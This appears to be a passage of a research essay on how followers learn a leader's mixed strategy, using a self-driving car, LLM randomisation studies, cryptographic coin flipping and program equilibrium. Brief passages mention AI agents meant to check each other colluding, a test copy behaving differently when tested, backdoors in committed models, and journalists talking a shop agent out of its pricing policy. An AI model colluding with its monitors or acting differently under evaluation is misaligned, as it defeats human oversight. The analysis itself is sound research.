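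A quota in random order is less predictable but still lowers the car's payoff. Suppose the car stops in exactly six meetings of every block of ten, and the pedestrian tracks how many stops and non-stops are left in the block, crossing only when more non-stops than stops remain. The car then drives on into a crossing pedestrian 1.16 times per block on average and earns −0.36 per meeting, which is less than it would earn by always stopping. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 are more predictable than this car, because they almost never began a sequence with the less likely letter.

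Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show that action frequencies can mislead an observer. They had four older models play ordinary matching pennies against copies of themselves for 50 rounds, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. At temperature zero, each of the three larger models and its copy alternated between heads and tails in step. Each player used heads and tails equally, so the paper's measure of distance from equilibrium was zero, yet in two of the three pairs the same player won all 50 rounds. The loser never adapted, even though its prompt showed that it needed to mismatch. Foster summarises the paper as finding that models lock into nearly pure actions in this game, but only the smallest of the four did.

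### Giving the model a random number

In another part of his experiment, Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1 from a tool, and they had to turn the number into an action themselves. All six models used the tool in almost every decision. Their usual rule was to choose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. With the tool, the models came close to the prescribed probabilities, and the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. A perfect randomiser would show an error of about 1.3 or 2.5 points, depending on the number of replies, so most of the remaining error is probably sampling noise.

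The tests were too small to rule out a slight bias, which would matter for a car close to its switching point. If the model is given p = 0.51 but stops 49% of the time, the car averages −4.08 instead of 0.98 once pedestrians have learned its true policy. The developer would need about 10,000 test decisions to measure how often the model stops to within one percentage point. At p = 0.6, a bias of two points in either direction changes the return by only 0.04. A leader that may not implement its policy exactly therefore has a reason to stay away from the switching point, even when followers know the policy exactly.

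The developer can also have ordinary software make the random draw and give the model only the result. Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested a similar setup with five models in a game where choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium. In each round, the system offered the model a randomly chosen move, which it could take or ignore. The weaker models mostly ignored the offer. The stronger ones took it more often when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium, but stopped taking it against weak opponents whose habits they could exploit. A leader that ignores the draw to exploit an opponent is no longer committed to its mixed strategy, though this may be good play in a contest.

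### When the model also chooses the strategy

Foster's study used an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The first player wins by matching the opponent's action, and matching on one particular action pays k times the base prize, with k = 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, the first player still chooses each action half the time, because that keeps the opponent indifferent, and only the opponent's mixture depends on k. But when the models reasoned without the tool at k = 8, they chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95% of replies. In the human experiment that the game comes from, 96% of subjects did so.

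The tool helped less here because some models did not use it. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning the patterns in half of a model's replies and playing against the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game. The second column covers only k = 4 and k = 8.

| Model | Decisions that used the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
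| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool available, the gains against the last four models are statistically distinguishable from zero. Qwen3.8 is in this group and Luna is not, more because of sample size than behaviour, since their estimates are almost equal and Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen3.8. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time and was still the easiest to exploit. In the second player's role at k = 8, it drew at random from the wrong distribution, choosing one action about 31% of the time when the equilibrium called for 12.5%.

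Foster read a sample of the replies that models gave without the tool. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action isn't unreasonable in a game that the prompt describes as a one-time decision. Both actions earn the same in equilibrium, so a player loses by picking one only if the opponent can predict the pick, for example from records of the same model in other games.

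The car's mixture is harder to keep to than an equilibrium mixture, because every stop for a waiting pedestrian forgoes a payoff of 2. A model that weighs up each meeting separately has a reason to ignore a draw of "stop". Foster's models followed their draws when the probabilities came from the instruction, but that task had no payoffs, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep to a prescribed mixture when one action has a higher payoff.

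## Disclosure, shared models and other ways to know a mixed policy

If followers can learn the leader's probabilities without estimating them from past actions, the inferability gap is zero for any mixture. In that sense, the tradeoff between randomness and readability comes entirely from sampling. But the alternatives to sampling require their own assumptions, and two of these alternatives still involve sampling.

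### Stating the probabilities

A developer can announce that its car stops with probability 0.6. Pedestrians who believe this don't need to estimate the probability, but they still can't predict the car's next action. The announcement doesn't help them verify the claim, and they have good reason to doubt it. The car never does worse when pedestrians wait, so a developer whose car never stops would make the same announcement.

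Economists call costless, non-binding statements of this kind cheap talk. According to earlier research summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), such statements can be informative if the two sides' interests are similar enough, and a speaker can also earn credibility through a reliable track record. The car's developer would probably need such a track record, or a legal penalty for lying, to be believed.

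A partly credible announcement would still save time. Suppose it raises the probability that pedestrians assign to the car being committed to p = 0.6 from 1% to 50%. The reputation bound on the number of misread meetings then falls from 229 to 34.

Language models often break their announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents plan privately, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six different games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10% to 98.6%. Some broken announcements left the whole group better off, as when Llama agents in a game about splitting a restaurant bill announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. But because some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, mixed groups had payoff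 gaps that lasted all ten rounds.

Those announcements concerned a single action, so everyone could check them at the end of the round. A stated probability is much harder to check, because a car can depart slightly from its stated stopping rate for hundreds of meetings before anyone can tell from the record.

Statements work better when one organisation runs both sides. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes a controller that sends a quality target and a cost subsidy directly to the program that carries out the task. The follower sees the leader's signal and doesn't have to infer it, although the signal isn't random.

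### A draw that the follower can check

Cryptography offers a way to verify individual draws. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) designed a protocol for two people, Alice and Bob, who don't trust each other and can't see each other's coins. It forces Alice to use random bits even when she would benefit from choosing them, and Bob doesn't learn the bits until Alice decides to prove what they were. The car needs both properties, because its developer is tempted to skip stops and pedestrians must not know the draw in advance.

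Blum's version relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but the idea is simpler with a hash function, which turns any number into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the number, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the code or find a second number that gives the same code. The car and a pedestrian's phone could use it as follows.

1. The developer publishes the rule "stop if the draw is below 0.6". Before a meeting, the car picks a secret random number between 0 and 1 and sends the phone its hash.
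2. The phone replies with a random number of its own.
3. The car adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and follows the rule. The pedestrian decides at the same moment whether to cross.
4. When both have moved, the car reveals its secret. The phone checks it against the hash, repeats the addition and compares the result with what the car did.

If the car's secret is 0.83 and the phone sends 0.41, the sum is 1.24, the draw is 0.24 and the car must stop. As long as the phone's number is random, every draw is equally likely whatever secret the car picked, so the car can't change the odds. The pedestrian can't change them either without knowing the secret. Real secrets have to be much longer than two digits, or the phone could hash all hundred possibilities and look for a match. Keybase's *Cryptographic coin flipping* describes a working scheme in which each participant commits to a random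 32-byte secret.

If the car follows its rule, a pedestrian at the first meeting knows that it stops with probability 0.6 and knows nothing more about the draw. Waiting is worth 1.2 to the pedestrian and crossing is worth 1, so the pedestrian waits, and the car earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 on average from the first round. A pedestrian who counted frequencies would have to see 17 actions before the car earned anything. With verified draws, the developer could also move p closer to one half, and a car with p = 0.51 would earn 0.98 immediately. The stochasticity level does not affect these results.

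The protocol therefore removes the need for estimation, makes each draw verifiable and keeps the next action unpredictable. A car that draws "stop" can still drive past a waiting pedestrian and gain 2, but the revealed secret then proves that it broke the rule. If pedestrians never trust the car again, it loses 0.80 in every later meeting, so cheating leaves it worse off if its horizon is longer than 3.5 meetings. Cripps and colleagues' result on fading reputations also no longer applies, because it depends on deviations that look like bad luck.

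A car that has cheated might refuse to reveal its secret, so pedestrians have to treat silence as cheating. Blum has both parties sign their messages so that a judge can force them to finish. The car must wait until the pedestrian has moved before revealing its secret, because revealing it earlier would give away the car's move.

The car could also cheat by drawing again. If it can claim a technical fault and redraw just once per meeting after drawing "stop", its stopping probability falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and pedestrians should cross. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, where someone runs several draws in parallel and submits the best one. Its solution is for the verifier to take the first valid draw after a set time.

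If a pedestrian has no phone to supply a number, a public source could. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes audits that publish a statement and then combine it with a later value from a randomness beacon, which broadcasts random numbers at regular intervals. Yeoh and colleagues point out that a beacon's users must trust its operators not to choose the numbers.

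Software agents could exchange these messages far more easily than a pedestrian at the kerb could, but the approach seems largely untried in games of this kind. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) leaves verifying mixed strategies to future work and suggests Blum's protocol as a candidate. If the agent is a language model, ordinary software should apply the rule to the draw, because even models with a random number tool don't always use it.

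### Reading or running the program

A follower could also inspect the leader's program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the prisoner's dilemma. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any other program.

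CliqueBot only compares text, so a harmless rewrite of the code ends the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Other programs simulate their opponent, which can loop forever when each simulates the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a fix that uses randomness. At each step, the program skips the simulation with a small probability ε, so the chain is certain to end, after about 1/ε steps on average, and this small amount of randomness makes the two programs easier for each other to read.

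Published code verifies the car's policy only if the car is running that code. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for language models that lets outsiders check whether a provider's computation matches the configuration it committed to, including the rule for randomly choosing words. The system doesn't protect against a backdoor in the committed model. The car's random numbers must also stay secret, or a pedestrian could run the published code with them and predict the car's next move.

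#### When inspection costs money

Even cheap inspection can fail if the follower has to pay for it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a follower who can pay to learn a leader's mixed strategy but not the outcome of the draw. In its example, Bob's robot asks Alice to invest $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, it takes her money. Alice should invest if the robot cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, so Bob has an incentive to submit a robot that barely meets this threshold. Alice then expects no profit from investing, so she can't recover the $2,000 cost of inspection. She therefore never inspects, and without inspecting she won't invest.

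The car game has the same problem. Pedestrians will pay for an inspection only if it might change what they do, so some cars must have a p below one half and others a p clearly above it. A developer would choose a p clearly above one half only if pedestrians crossed so often that driving on wasn't worthwhile. But then no developer would choose a p below one half, so nobody inspects, and the car earns 0, as it would without commitment. The developer can avoid this by binding itself to a policy before anyone decides whether to inspect, or a regulator could inspect the car once and publish the result.

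Kovařík and colleagues show that inspection can help if the follower has an intermediate option. If Alice can also partly trust the robot, with smaller gains and losses, she prefers full trust only when the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob then has to leave her enough profit to cover the inspection.

#### Language models as readers

Reading a stranger's code is hard in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code worked so poorly that the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. In Glass's game, players submit their strategies in plain language and a language model interprets them. Rewording a strategy no longer breaks cooperation, but the model sometimes misreads a strategy. With his payoffs, a player loses about five times as much when another player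 wrongly refuses to share as when it shares unnecessarily.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read code directly. They showed models 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Across models, accuracy was significantly lower for programs that use randomness.

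This result doesn't establish that randomness makes a policy harder to read even under full disclosure, though it might suggest it. A program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round will cooperate in all ten only 35% of the time. The correct answer depends partly on luck, so a model can understand the code perfectly and still get it wrong. Asking the model for the probability would be a better test.

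If the leader is a language model, nobody can read a stopping probability directly from its billions of parameters and its prompt. The follower can instead sample its behavior by running a copy many times before the first meeting. By the normal approximation used earlier, reducing the risk of misreading a car to one in a thousand takes about 230 runs for p = 0.6 and about 24,000 for p = 0.51. The copy must receive the same prompts as the real car and must not behave differently because it is being tested.

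Disclosure can also harm third parties. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI agents meant to check each other's work might use that knowledge to collude.

### Pooling records across copies

Pedestrians who meet a car only once could still use other people's records of identical cars. If a thousand copies have ten meetings a day each, a shared database gains 10,000 observations daily, which a single car would take almost three years to provide. Pooling speeds up estimation, but it doesn't verify that a particular car runs the common policy. It may also make the cars too predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* notes that copies of one model may share biases, so an opponent could learn a pattern from one copy and use it against the others.

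Pooling assumes that the copies behave alike. Suppose the database mixes equal numbers of cars with p = 0.6 and p = 0.3 because their operators wrote different prompts. The pooled frequency is 0.45, so pedestrians cross in front of all of them, and the cars with p = 0.6 average −3.20 because the other cars lower the pooled frequency.

Even an unlimited pooled record may be of little use for predicting one car's behaviour if behaviour varies between deployments. If stopping probabilities differ between deployments with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over all other cars predicts a given car's p about as well as 24 meetings with the car itself. Language models can vary by more than this for trivial reasons. *Do Language Models Mix?* found that Nemotron, when answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the prompt labelled the action Z than when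 the label was W. If both labels were equally common and the overall rate was near one half, a pooled record would predict behaviour only about as well as four direct observations.

Updates cause a similar problem over time. Wang warns that a model of how an agent responds can stop being valid after a model update or a change to the prompt template. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models write strategies for a repeated game. Aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with each other 8% of the time, and those from Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 41% of the time, though Flash and Pro are different tiers of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update. But Claude 4.6's strategies closely resembled those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Followers would have no way of knowing in advance whether an agent's old record still applied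 after an update.

### What deployments have measured

No deployment or large trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well one agent inferred another's mixed policy. Measuring this would require a leader with known probabilities and a record of how the follower's estimates or responses changed as it saw more actions. The available reports mostly measure deals and prices.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* ran a one-week marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings, with an agent on each side of every deal, partly to see whether stronger models would get better deals. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the agents of 69 employees made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Sellers using the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item than those using Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. People with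 weaker agents didn't clearly notice the disadvantage. This suggests that an agent's quality can be hard to judge from its results, but the figures don't show what the agents learned about each other.

In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61% of the time. This result measures how well an agent inferred the tastes of an owner it was trying to serve, not the policy of an opponent. Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, which slightly favours pooling records by model. Repeated runs like these could in principle show how much an agent's choices vary, but the comparison Anthropic reported was of outcomes.

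Simulated negotiations provide far more contact between agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale researchers analysed 15,000 negotiations among five leading models to find out which model comes out ahead and why. A large number of negotiations doesn't show that the agents learned each other's probabilities, or even that they had mixed policies to learn.

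Agents also have limited infrastructure for disclosing their policies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a protocol that agents from different companies use to communicate. A2A's "agent cards" describe what an agent can do to other agents, but the protocol doesn't address how the agent behaves strategically.

There is even less evidence on pricing. The closest case is an AI-run shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, described in PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. They could persuade it to abandon its pricing policy, so they didn't need to infer what that policy was.
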